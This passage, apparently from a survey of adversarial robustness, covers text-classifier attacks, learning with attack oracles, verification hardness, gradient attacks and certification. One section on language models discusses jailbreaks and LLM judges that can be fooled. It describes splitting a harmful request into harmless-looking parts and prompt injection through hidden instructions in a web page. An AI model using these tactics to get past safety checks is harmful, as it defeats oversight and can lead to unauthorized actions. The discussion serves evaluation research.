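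Morris and colleagues tested two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier's prediction changes. People rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below the researchers' minimum of 4. In one film review, TextFooler replaced "riveting" with "baffling". When people judged whether single sentences were real or altered by TextFooler, they were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

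Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits. The attack measures the similarity of two words, or of two sentences, by the angle between the vectors that represent them. They used human ratings to choose stricter minimum similarities for both, and added a grammar checker. The table compares the original attack with the stricter one:

| Dataset | Meaning rating, original | Meaning rating, stricter | Attack success, original | Attack success, stricter |
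|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR film-review sentences | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | – | – | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI sentence pairs | – | – | 95.1% | 14.8% |

This result shows how much a reported success rate depends on the chosen set. Removing only the limit on word similarity raised success back to between 52.9% and 87.1%, whereas removing only the grammar checker raised it by less than two points. Some of the lost attacks may still have been valid, since strict similarity limits can also reject rewordings that keep the meaning. Individual texts can also fall short even when the average rating is 4.

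The choice of set can also make one attack look better than another. TextFooler's developers reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's, but the advantage came from looser limits. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often (12.0% versus 10.6% on the MR sentences under the strict limits).

An edit can preserve a text's meaning and still change its correct label. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" can do this if the task is to tell modern English from Early Modern English. For film reviews, the label is the sentiment, and *Elephant in the Room* (2020) reports that all the attacks it evaluated tended to change the original sentiment to achieve a higher success rate. If an attack turns a positive review into a negative one and the classifier answers "negative", the classifier is right, but its answer counts as an error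 under the corrupted-instance definition.

### Language models and automated judges

With large language models, even the starting text often disappears. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safeguards and makes it produce harmful content. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, which appeared in its conference version in 2026, observe that researchers almost always let the attacker use any input, because harmful output is unwanted whatever the user typed. Membership in the set is then trivial, and the difficult judgement shifts from the input to the output. If m(z) is the model's answer to z, and J is 1 for harmful answers and 0 otherwise, the worst-case loss is

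$$\sup_{z} J(z, m(z)).$$

Rando and colleagues say that most models can still produce harmful output under attack, so this loss is 1 for most of them and is of little use for comparing them. An input also should not count if it only makes the model repeat harmful text the user has just supplied, because this reveals little about the model's weaknesses. Researchers have no agreed rule for excluding such cases.

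J is also vague because "harmful" has no formal definition, and people without the relevant expertise may be unable to tell whether technical instructions would work. Researchers commonly use another language model as the judge. Rando and colleagues point out that these judges are less reliable than people, often count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, and may be open to attack themselves.

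A defence can also miss the same harmful answers as the judge. Suppose a model writes 100 harmful answers, the judge flags 80 of them, and the defence blocks the same 80. The judge classifies the 20 that get through as harmless, so the measured failure rate is zero.

Some researchers argue that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, while an image classifier has to keep giving the right label. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look harmless. A judge that reads one answer at a time could then approve every part.

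### When the more meaningful set is worth its cost

A set based on meaning fits many real attacks better than a norm ball, and it doesn't penalise a classifier for recognising that the correct label has changed. But having people judge meaning during training is as impractical as having them judge visibility, so developers still need a computed set. People can then review only the failures that an attack finds.

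A vague set also makes progress hard to measure, because a better score may come from a different jury or a looser limit. Rando and colleagues say that a demonstration meant to expose a real security problem can be valuable without an exact definition of harm, provided the potential harm is clear and immediate. For scientific comparison, they recommend narrow problems with formal definitions, like the norm ball for images.

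Some attacks on language models can be tested exactly for harm even though the inputs have no bound. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, to make it take an unauthorised action. If the action is sending an email, software in a simulated environment can check whether the model sent it. Building realistic environments takes a lot of work, but the result doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation of the text.

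## What could be learned with a perfect attack oracle?

Norm balls, perceptual distances and juries are attempts to decide which pictures belong to the perturbation set U(x). Learning theorists can leave that question open and study what kind of access to U a learner needs. The easiest case is when the learner is given U exactly.

### Learning when the set is known

With a training sample of m examples and a class H of classifiers, the robust empirical risk minimiser (RERM) picks

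$$\hat h \in \arg\min_{h \in H} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \sup_{z \in U(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\{h(z) \neq y_i\}.$$

RERM always returns a member of H, which can make robust learning impossible. In 2019, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro avoided this restriction with an improper learner, which may output a classifier outside H. It uses RERM to train many classifiers one after another, giving more weight to what earlier ones got wrong, and combines them by vote. Their proof covers every class of finite VC dimension d, but Hanneke and Shaeiri note that its sample bound grows with d·d\*, where d\* is the dual VC dimension.

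The dual VC dimension, d\*, swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the largest number of classifiers in H for which every possible combination of labels occurs on some input. For thresholds, d\* is 1, because no input gets label 1 from the stricter of two thresholds and label 0 from the more lenient one. But in the worst case d\* is 2^(d+1) − 1, or 2,047 when d is 10, so the 2019 bound could be exponential in d.

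The proofs from August and September 2026 use bagging, a vote among classifiers trained on random subsamples, to remove d\* from the sample bound. Suppose a picture has 100 allowed alterations and each RERM misclassifies just one, chosen more or less at random. Every RERM then has a robust loss of 1 on that picture. But only about 1% of the RERMs misclassify any given alteration, so the majority vote labels all 100 correctly.

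Montasser proved that RERMs behave similarly whenever some classifier in H has zero robust risk. For a random example, the share of RERMs that any single alteration can fool is on average about d/m, up to a logarithmic factor. A single RERM's robust risk may not shrink as m grows, because the adversary can choose a different alteration for each RERM. But the adversary can fool a majority vote only with one alteration that fools at least half the voters.

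### Why the vote generalises

Hanneke and Shaeiri's proof uses binomial bagging, which forms a subsample by tossing a fair coin for each of the m training examples. The exact form of the method trains a RERM on each of the 2^m possible subsamples and takes the majority vote.

Each test of the vote removes one example i, trains on the rest and checks whether the resulting vote is robustly correct on example i. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that at most 60d of the m tests can fail, however large m is. Let q be the number of failed tests, and for each failed test i, let z_i be an alteration in U(x_i) that the vote gets wrong.

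1. Half of all subsamples omit example i, and these supply the voters in its test. At least half of those voters get z_i wrong, so at least a quarter of all subsamples produce a classifier that gets z_i wrong.
2. The average classifier therefore gets at least q/4 of the chosen alterations wrong. No classifier can get more than q wrong, so at least 1/16 of the subsamples must produce classifiers with q/5 or more errors.
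3. On q inputs, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of right and wrong answers, provided q is at least d. Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least a fraction 1/(16(eq/d)^d) of the subsamples.
4. A RERM is robustly correct on every example it trains on. If its classifier gets z_i wrong, its subsample must have omitted example i. All the subsamples behind the pattern in step 3 therefore omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsamples do that.

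Comparing the fractions in steps 3 and 4 gives

$$2^{q/5} \le 16\left(\frac{eq}{d}\right)^{d}.$$

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only polynomially, so the inequality fails once q reaches 60d. For d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,600.

A fresh example is statistically the same as one removed at random from the sample, so a vote trained on m − 1 examples has an expected robust risk of at most 60d/m. For thresholds, this bound falls to 5% at about 1,200 examples. The constant is loose, since the direct argument for thresholds needed only 60 examples to reach 5% with 95% confidence. The proof doesn't depend on the size or shape of U, and it uses only one alteration per example. Hanneke and Shaeiri then turn the bound on expected risk into a high-probability guarantee by averaging over votes trained on successively longer portions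 of the sample.

Training 2^m RERMs is impossible in practice, but training a random selection of them is enough. Montasser's version needs a number of RERM calls proportional to the dual VC dimension d\*, plus a term for the confidence level. He also proved that some classes require at least d\* calls. Any learner that makes fewer calls on these classes has at least a one-in-three chance of a robust risk above 20%, however many examples it trains on. In ordinary learning, a vote of three classifiers is enough. The number of calls therefore still depends on d\*, although the number of examples no longer does.

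Each call still requires an exact search over U, and Hanneke and Shaeiri state that their learner is given U. If U is the set of changes people can't see, the theorem shows that enough examples exist, but nobody can run the algorithm.

### Replacing knowledge of the set with queries

In 2021, Montasser and colleagues asked whether a learner could manage without any description of U. They gave it access to a perfect attack oracle O_U, which takes a classifier f and a labelled example (x, y) and answers

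$$O_U(f,(x,y)) = \begin{cases} \text{"robust"} & \text{if } f(z) = y \text{ for every } z \in U(x), \\ \text{some } z \in U(x) \text{ with } f(z) \neq y & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The learner finds out about the perturbation set U only through the oracle's answers, so the same learning algorithm works for norm balls, rotations or "images that are indistinguishable to the human eye". A developer who wants a different set only has to supply a different attack. To cover several sets at once, the developer can query one oracle for each and report any failure.

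This arrangement resembles adversarial training, where the training algorithm also has access to the perturbation set only through an attack. Adversarial training had no comparable theory at the time. Montasser and colleagues pointed out that nobody had proved the classifiers it produces would resist new attacks from U, or even the same attack on new examples.

An oracle can check a classifier but can't choose one from H, so the learner also needs a rule for revising its classifier after each failure. An ordinary learning algorithm is poorly suited to this task. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020), in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, showed that a procedure that can only call an ordinary learner must, in the worst case, make a number of calls proportional to the logarithm of the number of allowed alterations, even if it is given U. For colour images of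 224 by 224 pixels with changes of up to 8 levels, the base-2 logarithm is about 615,000. They avoided this dependence by using an online learner, which updates its classifier after each mistake.

### Littlestone dimension

An online learner receives one input at a time, predicts its label and then sees the correct one. An adversary chooses the inputs and can choose the correct labels as it goes, as long as some classifier in H agrees with all of them. The Littlestone dimension of H, lit(H), is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force the best possible learner to make.

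The formal definition uses a binary tree in which each branching point holds an input and its two branches stand for the labels 0 and 1. The tree is valid for H if, for every path from top to bottom, some classifier in H gives the inputs on that path exactly the labels along it. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest valid tree whose paths all have the same length, or infinity if such trees can be arbitrarily deep.

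The adversary starts at the top of the tree and presents the input there. Whatever the learner predicts, the adversary declares the other label correct and follows that branch. The learner makes one mistake per level, and the adversary never contradicts itself, because some classifier in H matches every label along the path.

The learner can also guarantee no more mistakes than that. Nick Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm, from 1987, keeps every classifier that matches the labels seen so far. For a new input, it splits these classifiers into those that output 0 and those that output 1, and predicts the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups can't both have the full dimension of the set, because a deeper valid tree would then exist, so every mistake lowers the dimension of the remaining set by at least 1.

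The VC dimension is never larger than the Littlestone dimension, because the adversary in the VC dimension must choose all the inputs in advance. The gap can be wide, as it is for thresholds on the inputs 1 to 1,024. For each t from 1 to 1,024, threshold t labels inputs up to and including t as 1 and the rest as 0. This class has VC dimension 1. An adversary who always presents an input that splits the remaining thresholds in half can force 10 mistakes, since 2^10 = 1,024, so the Littlestone dimension is 10.

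### CycleRobust step by step

CycleRobust, the simpler of the two main algorithms in the 2021 paper, connects an online learner to the oracle:

1. Start the online learner with no data and take its initial classifier h.
2. Go through the training examples in order, and query the oracle about h and each example.
3. Whenever the oracle returns a misclassified alteration z of an example with label y, give the pair (z, y) to the online learner as a correction, and continue with the updated h.
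4. If the whole pass produced no corrections, output h. Otherwise, start another pass.

Suppose the training sample contains 200 with label 1 and 500 with label 0, and U(x) contains every whole number within 140 of x. The learner doesn't know this radius. The perturbation sets run from 60 to 340 and from 360 to 640, so the robust thresholds are 340 to 359.

The online learner in this example is a halving learner, which keeps a list of candidate thresholds and labels each input by majority vote among them. This is equivalent to using a threshold in the middle of the list. We assume the oracle always returns the least informative error, which is the one nearest the learner's current threshold.

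| Current threshold | Point that fails | Alteration returned | Correct label | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 500 | 512 | 0 | 1–511 |
| 256 | 200 | 257 | 1 | 257–511 |
| 384 | 500 | 384 | 0 | 257–383 |
| 320 | 200 | 321 | 1 | 321–383 |
| 352 | none | – | – | 321–383 |

CycleRobust stops with the threshold at 352, after four corrections and eight queries. It has found a classifier that works without finding the radius. Even if someone told the learner that both sets are symmetric intervals with the same whole-number radius, the oracle's answers would fit any radius from 121 to 147.

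Each correction removes at least half of the candidates, because the majority predicted the wrong label. A correction never removes a robust threshold, because robust thresholds label every member of both sets correctly. A halving learner that starts with 1,024 candidates therefore needs at most 10 corrections to reach a single candidate. Here it needs at most 5, because the 20 robust thresholds always remain and a sixth halving would leave no more than 16 candidates.

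For other classes, the Standard Optimal Algorithm replaces the halving learner. If some h\* in H is robustly correct on the sample, it correctly labels every alteration the oracle returns. The corrections are then a sequence of mistakes on data that h\* labels perfectly, so there are at most lit(H) of them.

Montasser and colleagues state the resulting bounds as

$$m = O\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{lit}(H) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}\right) \text{ examples} \qquad\text{and}\qquad m \cdot \mathrm{lit}(H) \text{ oracle calls}.$$

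Every pass except the last must produce a correction, so the number of corrections limits the number of passes and therefore the number of calls. The last pass adds another m calls.

The sample bound relies on the fact that at most k = lit(H) training examples trigger a correction, and deleting the others would leave the final classifier unchanged. If the sample is divided into 2k equal blocks, these examples lie in at most k of them, so some k blocks alone would have produced the same classifier. The other k blocks therefore act as a fresh test set, and the classifier is robustly correct on all of it.

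For any particular choice of blocks, a classifier with robust risk above ε passes such a test with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m/2). There are fewer than 4^k ways to choose the blocks, so the probability that CycleRobust outputs a classifier with robust risk above ε is at most

$$4^{k} e^{-\varepsilon m/2}.$$

For the 1,024 thresholds, with ε = δ = 0.05, this requires about 680 examples. Eleven passes over them take at most 7,480 oracle calls.

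If no classifier in H has zero robust risk, the halving learner can discard the best one for getting a single correction wrong. In this agnostic setting, Montasser and colleagues use a weighted vote, which reduces the weight of classifiers that get a correction wrong but never removes them. They guarantee a robust risk of at most twice the best in the class, plus ε. The method needs on the order of (lit(H) log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, and the number of oracle calls grows as the square of that quantity.

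A factor of two matters a lot when the best classifier already fails on 30% of examples. Montasser and colleagues can remove the factor, but their method runs CycleRobust on every subset of the sample to find the largest one on which zero robust loss is possible. With 100 examples, that takes more than 10^30 runs.

### Fewer examples, more queries

CycleRobust needs more examples as the Littlestone dimension grows, even if the VC dimension stays small. With 2^1000 thresholds, the Littlestone dimension is 1,000 while the VC dimension is still 1. Robust Learner against Unknown Adversaries (RLUA), the other algorithm in the 2021 paper, needs on the order of d·d\*²/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the Littlestone dimension.

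RLUA uses CycleRobust as a RERM that doesn't require U to be known, since CycleRobust's output has zero robust loss on the examples it receives. RLUA first runs CycleRobust on every subset of the training sample up to a small fixed size, which produces a large pool of classifiers. It must then identify which alterations matter to the pool without being able to list the members of U.

To do this, RLUA constructs artificial classifiers. For a training example (x, y), it keeps a list P of known members of U(x), which at first contains only x. It builds a classifier that answers y on an input only if the pool treats that input exactly as it treats some member of P. If U(x) contains an alteration that the pool treats in a new way, the artificial classifier gets it wrong, and the oracle has to reveal such an alteration. RLUA adds it to P, rebuilds the classifier and queries the oracle again, until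 the oracle finds no more errors.

For instance, suppose the pool contains only the thresholds 330 and 350, and x is the point 200 from the earlier example. Both thresholds label every input up to 330 as 1, including 200. The artificial classifier therefore outputs 1 up to 330 and 0 above. The oracle returns an error between 331 and 340, say 335, where the two thresholds give different labels. After 335 is added to the list, the artificial classifier outputs 1 up to 350, and the oracle reports that it is robust. The points 200 and 335 now represent all 281 members of U(200), since any vote among pool members that labels both correctly also labels the other 279 correctly.

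RLUA then trains a series of voters on the representative alterations, giving more weight to those that earlier voters got wrong, until at least five ninths of the voters are right about each one. Finally, it keeps a random selection of the voters, and the number it keeps depends on d\*. The vote generalises because a small number of the original examples determines it, which is similar to the reason CycleRobust generalises.

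RLUA needs many oracle calls to achieve its guarantee, about 2^(d²d\*²) · lit(H), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. If d and d\* are both 10, the exponent is around 10,000.

Montasser's 2026 paper reduces this number of queries to lit(H) times a polynomial in d and d\*. It combines the bagging theorem with the earlier use of CycleRobust as a RERM. Bagging needs a number of RERMs that grows only with d\*, and CycleRobust can produce each one with about lit(H) queries per training example, so the exhaustive pool is unnecessary. The 2021 paper had set a bound of this form as a goal, along with a more ambitious one depending only on d and lit(H).

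### Why the Littlestone dimension can't be avoided

All these query bounds contain a factor of lit(H). To show that some dependence on lit(H) is unavoidable, Montasser and colleagues hide one of many possible perturbation sets from the learner and count the queries needed to identify it.

Take the 1,024 inputs and thresholds again. Half of all examples are the point 1 with label 1, and the other half are the point 1,024 with label 0. The learner may know this distribution perfectly. Choose a secret number s from 1 to 1,023 and let

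$$U(1) = \{1, \dots, s\}, \qquad U(1024) = \{s+1, \dots, 1024\}.$$

Every input now belongs to exactly one of the two sets, so the only classifier with zero robust risk is the threshold at s. Any other classifier, whether or not it is in the class, gets some input wrong and has a robust risk of at least 1/2. The learner must therefore identify s exactly.

The oracle can make its answers almost useless by always returning the misclassified alteration closest to the original point. When the learner asks about a threshold at 512 and the point 1, the oracle returns 513 if s is above 512 and "robust" otherwise. More complicated classifiers don't help, because each query still has only two possible answers. A deterministic learner can reach at most 2^T different conclusions after T answers, so it needs at least 10 queries to cover all 1,023 possible values of s. The theorem in the 2021 paper also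 covers learners that make random choices, and its lower bound on the number of queries is half the base-2 logarithm of the number of hidden sets, which is 5 here.

Extra training examples do not help, because the learner already knows everything about the distribution. It lacks information about U, which only the oracle can supply.

The argument extends to other classes because every class with a large Littlestone dimension contains a sequence of classifiers that behave like thresholds on some list of inputs. If the dimension is infinite, these sequences can be arbitrarily long, and no fixed number of queries is enough. Together with the guarantee for CycleRobust, this means a class is learnable in the perfect attack oracle model exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite.

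Thresholds on the real line fail this condition. Their VC dimension is 1, but their Littlestone dimension is infinite because the adversary can keep halving an interval forever. When the perturbation radius was known, 60 examples were enough to learn a robust threshold. If the perturbation set is hidden and can take any form, even a perfect oracle and unlimited examples aren't enough.

For classes with a finite Littlestone dimension, lit(H), the general lower bound grows only with log log lit(H), whereas the upper bounds grow at least in proportion to lit(H). If lit(H) is 1,000, the lower bound is only two queries. The two bounds are close for thresholds, but Montasser and colleagues left open whether every class needs a number of queries proportional to its Littlestone dimension.

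The impossibility result also holds only when the perturbation sets meet without a gap. In the worked example, the gap between 340 and 360 left 20 robust thresholds, which limited the halving learner to 5 corrections. On a real interval, if the robust thresholds occupy a fraction γ of the range, the same argument limits the learner to log₂(1/γ) corrections. Knowing that such a gap exists already means knowing something about the perturbation set.

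Computers also store numbers with finite precision, which makes every class finite, and the halving argument shows that a finite class H has a Littlestone dimension of at most log₂|H|. This restores learnability in principle, but the bounds can be very large. A network with a million 16-bit weights can represent at most 2^16,000,000 classifiers, so its Littlestone dimension is at most 16 million. If the dimension were close to that limit, CycleRobust's guarantee for a robust risk of 5% would require almost 900 million examples and up to 16 million passes over them.

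### What the theorems assume about the oracle

The guarantees require the oracle never to miss an error. In the worked example, if the oracle wrongly reported that the first threshold, 512, was robust at the point 500, CycleRobust would stop after one pass with a classifier that fails on half its training sample. An attack that sometimes misses errors supports only weaker guarantees.

The oracle must also never return an alteration from outside U(x). If, for the second correction, it had returned 400 as an alteration of the point 200, the halving learner would have discarded every threshold below 400, including all 20 robust ones. A perfect oracle therefore needs an exact membership test as well as an exhaustive search. The learner doesn't need to be given U, but Montasser and colleagues acknowledge that whoever programs the oracle has to specify U inside it.

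The oracle must also accept whatever classifier the learner submits. In the worked example, CycleRobust submits only thresholds, but RLUA submits artificial classifiers that usually lie outside H. An attack designed for neural networks follows the gradient of the network's error, and a classifier built from exact matches between lists of labels has no useful gradient. Montasser and colleagues leave open how to implement such queries in practice. The proofs also assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same query.

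The bounds limit the number of queries, not the time needed to answer them. A query about the 8-level set of colour images counts as one call, although that set is far too large to enumerate.

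## Why is there no perfect attack oracle?

A perfect attack oracle either returns an error, meaning a member of U(x) that the classifier mislabels, or reports that none exists. An error is easy to check with one run of the classifier and one membership test. A report that no errors exist is a claim about every member of the set, so no single image can confirm it.

Even for a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the ℓ∞ ball of 8 levels contains up to 17^3072 images, or about 10^3780. A computer testing a trillion images a second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^30 of them.

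*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) therefore treats the share of images that survive an attack as only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. But a large perturbation set doesn't by itself make the search hopeless. The intervals on the number line contain infinitely many points, and testing the two ends of each was enough. An oracle for neural networks would need a similar shortcut.

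### Exact search is hard even for simple networks

Many networks consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute max(0, y). Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that it is NP-complete to decide whether such a network can produce a specified output from a specified range of inputs. An algorithm that decided every case quickly would therefore also give fast algorithms for a large family of problems for which researchers have found none in decades of trying. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

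Their proof turns a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. A variant of their construction with a single output leads directly to the attack oracle:

1. Make each variable an input between 0 and 1, and represent "not a" by 1 − a.
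2. For a clause with the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, compute 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃). This is 1 if the values add up to at least 1, and less otherwise.
3. For each input, compute its distance from ½, which takes two ReLUs. Between 0 and 1, this distance reaches ½ only at the two ends.
4. Add everything up. With n clauses and k variables, the total reaches its maximum of n + k/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1 and every clause is true.

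Let the classifier return label 1 if the total reaches that maximum and label 0 otherwise. Take the formula "(a or b or not c) and (not a or not b or c)", for which the maximum is 3.5:

| a, b, c | First clause | Second clause | Distances from ½ | Total | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1 |

The inputs with every coordinate between 0 and 1 form an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½ around the point in the top row. That ball contains an input with label 1 exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. An oracle that could always determine whether the classifier gives every input in the ball the label 0 would therefore solve 3-SAT.

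Without the distances, setting every input to ½ would make every clause count as true, even in a formula that no assignment satisfies. Katz and colleagues tried to force the inputs towards 0 or 1 in a different way, which fails to exclude ½. Sälzer and Lange (2022) repaired this flaw in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*. They also repaired the argument that solutions are quick to check, which had assumed without proof that some solution can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. The theorem stands, and they proved that the problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also remains hard if the weights and biases can take only three values (one negative, zero and one positive).

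Even approximating the size of the smallest change that fools a network is hard. Call that size r₀, and suppose an algorithm guarantees that no change smaller than r fools the network. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, proved that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can always keep the ratio r₀/r below about ln n, where n is the number of neurons. The proof covers the ℓ₁ norm and uses the known difficulty of SET-COVER, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few of the available sets as possible. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9, but the theorem describes the trend for large networks and doesn't fix the ratio at any particular size.

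These are worst-case results. If P ≠ NP, they rule out a fast oracle that works on every ReLU network, but they leave open whether a particular trained network can be searched quickly. A network trained to recognise animals may be much easier to search than one that encodes a logic puzzle.

### How gradient attacks search, and how they miss

Practical attacks follow the slope of the network's error. The usual example is projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Mądry and colleagues used in adversarial training. Against an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, it works as follows:

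1. Start at x or at a random point in the ball.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss, which shows whether raising or lowering each input value would increase the classifier's error.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that increases the error.
4. Project the result back into the ball, and cut off any value outside the valid range.
5. Repeat until the classifier errs or the steps run out, then perhaps try again from another random start.

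If L is the loss and Π the projection, one step is

$$z_{t+1} = \Pi\big(z_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_z L(h; z_t, y))\big).$$

The gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of z, so PGD can miss an error that lies very close by. Suppose that x is 0, the perturbation set runs from −1 to 1, and a classifier gives the right label whenever the score

$$s(z) = 1 - 20\max(0, z - 0.9)$$

is positive. The score is 1 everywhere up to 0.9, then falls steeply and is negative beyond 0.95. At 0 the gradient is zero, so PGD started there never moves, however many steps it takes. A random start helps only if it lands above 0.9, which happens 5% of the time, so it takes 14 starts to have a better-than-even chance of finding the error.

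Restarts become far less useful in higher dimensions. If the score is flat unless each of ten input values exceeds 0.9, a random start lands in that region about once in ten trillion attempts.

Flat regions of this kind have misled researchers. Some defences made gradients vanish or become random without removing the errors, so attacks stalled and the defences appeared robust. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that seven of nine recently accepted defences relied on this effect. Their modified attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other one partly. In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry broke thirteen more defences, many of which had already withstood attacks that their developers had adapted to them. Tramèr and his colleagues designed a separate attack for each defence because no single method worked against all of them.

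Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 in response to evaluations that used weak or badly tuned attacks. It runs four attacks in a fixed sequence and has no settings for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They use different loss functions, so one may still have a gradient to follow where the other is flat. The third looks for the smallest change that crosses the classifier's decision boundary, and the fourth, Square, searches at random without gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail.

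Fixed attacks make scores comparable, but they don't reveal how many errors remain. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that a high score may reflect a strong defence or a weak attack, and that AutoAttack provides no way to tell them apart. They assembled new combinations of attacks using 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others. Each network classified 1,000 images, and the largest combinations could run a network forwards or backwards 12,000 times per image. At AutoAttack's standard radii, the results for the 13 test networks were:

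| Norm | Networks on which the new attacks did at least as well | Average change in robust accuracy | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁ | 10 | −0.6 points | 2.5 points |
| ℓ₂ | 13 | −1.5 points | 4.8 points |
| ℓ∞ | 5 | +0.2 points | 0.2 points |

The largest drop was for an ImageNet network whose accuracy fell from 20.3% under AutoAttack to 15.5%. AutoAttack had missed adversarial examples for almost a quarter of the images it reported as robust. Under ℓ∞, the norm most of these networks were trained to resist, the new attacks found almost no adversarial examples that AutoAttack had missed.

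This agreement makes it less likely that many errors remain inside the ℓ∞ balls, but it doesn't prove that none do. Scionis and colleagues combined only gradient-based attacks, and they acknowledge that their method can't faithfully evaluate defences that hide the gradient. Because the attacks share this weakness, they can all miss the same errors and still agree.

More computation can only lower an attack-based score. Scionis and colleagues use this to save effort when comparing defences. If a new network scores worse after 4,000 queries than an established one after 12,000, they reject the new network without running the remaining queries. The new network's score can't rise, but a better attack might still lower the established network's score below it. The ranking is certain only if someone can prove a minimum score for the established network that is above the new network's score.

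### Certificates prove robustness but leave cases undecided

Proving such a minimum is the purpose of certification. A certifier asserts that a classifier is robust on an example only when it has a proof, or at least a statistical guarantee. Its main forms differ from attacks in what their answers assert:

| Procedure | Can it return an error? | What does "robust" mean? | When does it fall short? |
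|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Yes | It never asserts this | It may miss errors |
| Complete verifier | Yes | Proved for the whole set | It may take too long |
| Relaxation | No | Proved for the whole set | It may fail to certify a robust classifier |
| Randomised smoothing | No | Very probably true, for a modified classifier | It certifies only a limited radius |

An attack and a certifier together give upper and lower bounds on the true robust accuracy. If an attack fails on 700 of 1,000 images and a certifier proves robustness on 500, the true robust accuracy is between 50% and 70%. The 200 images that the attack can't fool and the certifier can't prove robust remain undecided. This is a serious problem for an algorithm such as CycleRobust, which needs an error to correct its classifier or an assurance that no errors remain before it can stop.

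A small network shows how the first two kinds of certifier work. Let the input z lie between −1 and 1, and let the score be

$$s(z) = 0.2 + 0.8\max(0, z) + 0.2\max(0, -z).$$

The classifier is correct as long as the score is positive, which it always is, since its minimum is 0.2 at z = 0.

A complete verifier considers each ReLU both on and off. The score is 0.2 + 0.8z when z is at least 0, and 0.2 − 0.2z when z is at most 0. Each piece is a straight line, so checking its ends proves that the score never falls below 0.2. In a larger network, each combination of on and off units gives a linear programming problem, which standard methods solve efficiently. The difficulty is that n units can have up to 2^n combinations.

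Reluplex avoids many of these splits by working with all the ReLUs together and splitting one only when necessary. Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so up to 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations. Weng and colleagues reported in 2018 that verifying one of these networks at a single input could take a few hours, and that the method was infeasible even for a small classifier of handwritten digits. Reluplex also computes with rounded numbers, and Katz and colleagues left replaying its results in exact arithmetic to later work.

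Relaxation avoids splitting by replacing each ReLU with two straight lines that enclose it. If the input y of a ReLU can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, Weng and colleagues use the bounds

$$\frac{u}{u-l}\,y \;\le\; \max(0,y) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(y-l).$$

In the small network, l is −1 and u is 1 for both ReLUs, so the lower lines are z/2 and −z/2. Substituting them gives

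$$s(z) \ge 0.2 + 0.4z - 0.1z = 0.2 + 0.3z.$$

At z = −1 this bound is −0.1, so the relaxation can't certify the classifier, even though the classifier makes no errors. If z can move only half as far, the bound stays at or above 0.05 and the relaxation certifies the classifier. The method can certify only radii below two thirds, although the classifier is robust at every radius.

On small networks, Weng and colleagues certified radii that were a third to a half of the exact values, more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. Their method also handled networks with more than 10,000 neurons in tens of seconds per image on a single processor core. Later verifiers alternate between relaxing and splitting, which lets them prove more but still takes exponential time in the worst case. Attacks are still the usual test for large image classifiers, rather than exact verification. RobustBench, the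 standard leaderboard, ranks models by how many images AutoAttack fails on, and the evaluations by Salvatore and colleagues and by Scionis and colleagues also rely on attacks.

Randomised smoothing works with much larger networks because it needs no information about their internal structure. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the original classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most common label. The resulting vote is a new classifier, and the certificate applies only to that. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if the winning label has a probability of at least p, which must exceed ½, the vote stays the same for every change of Euclidean length less than

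$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

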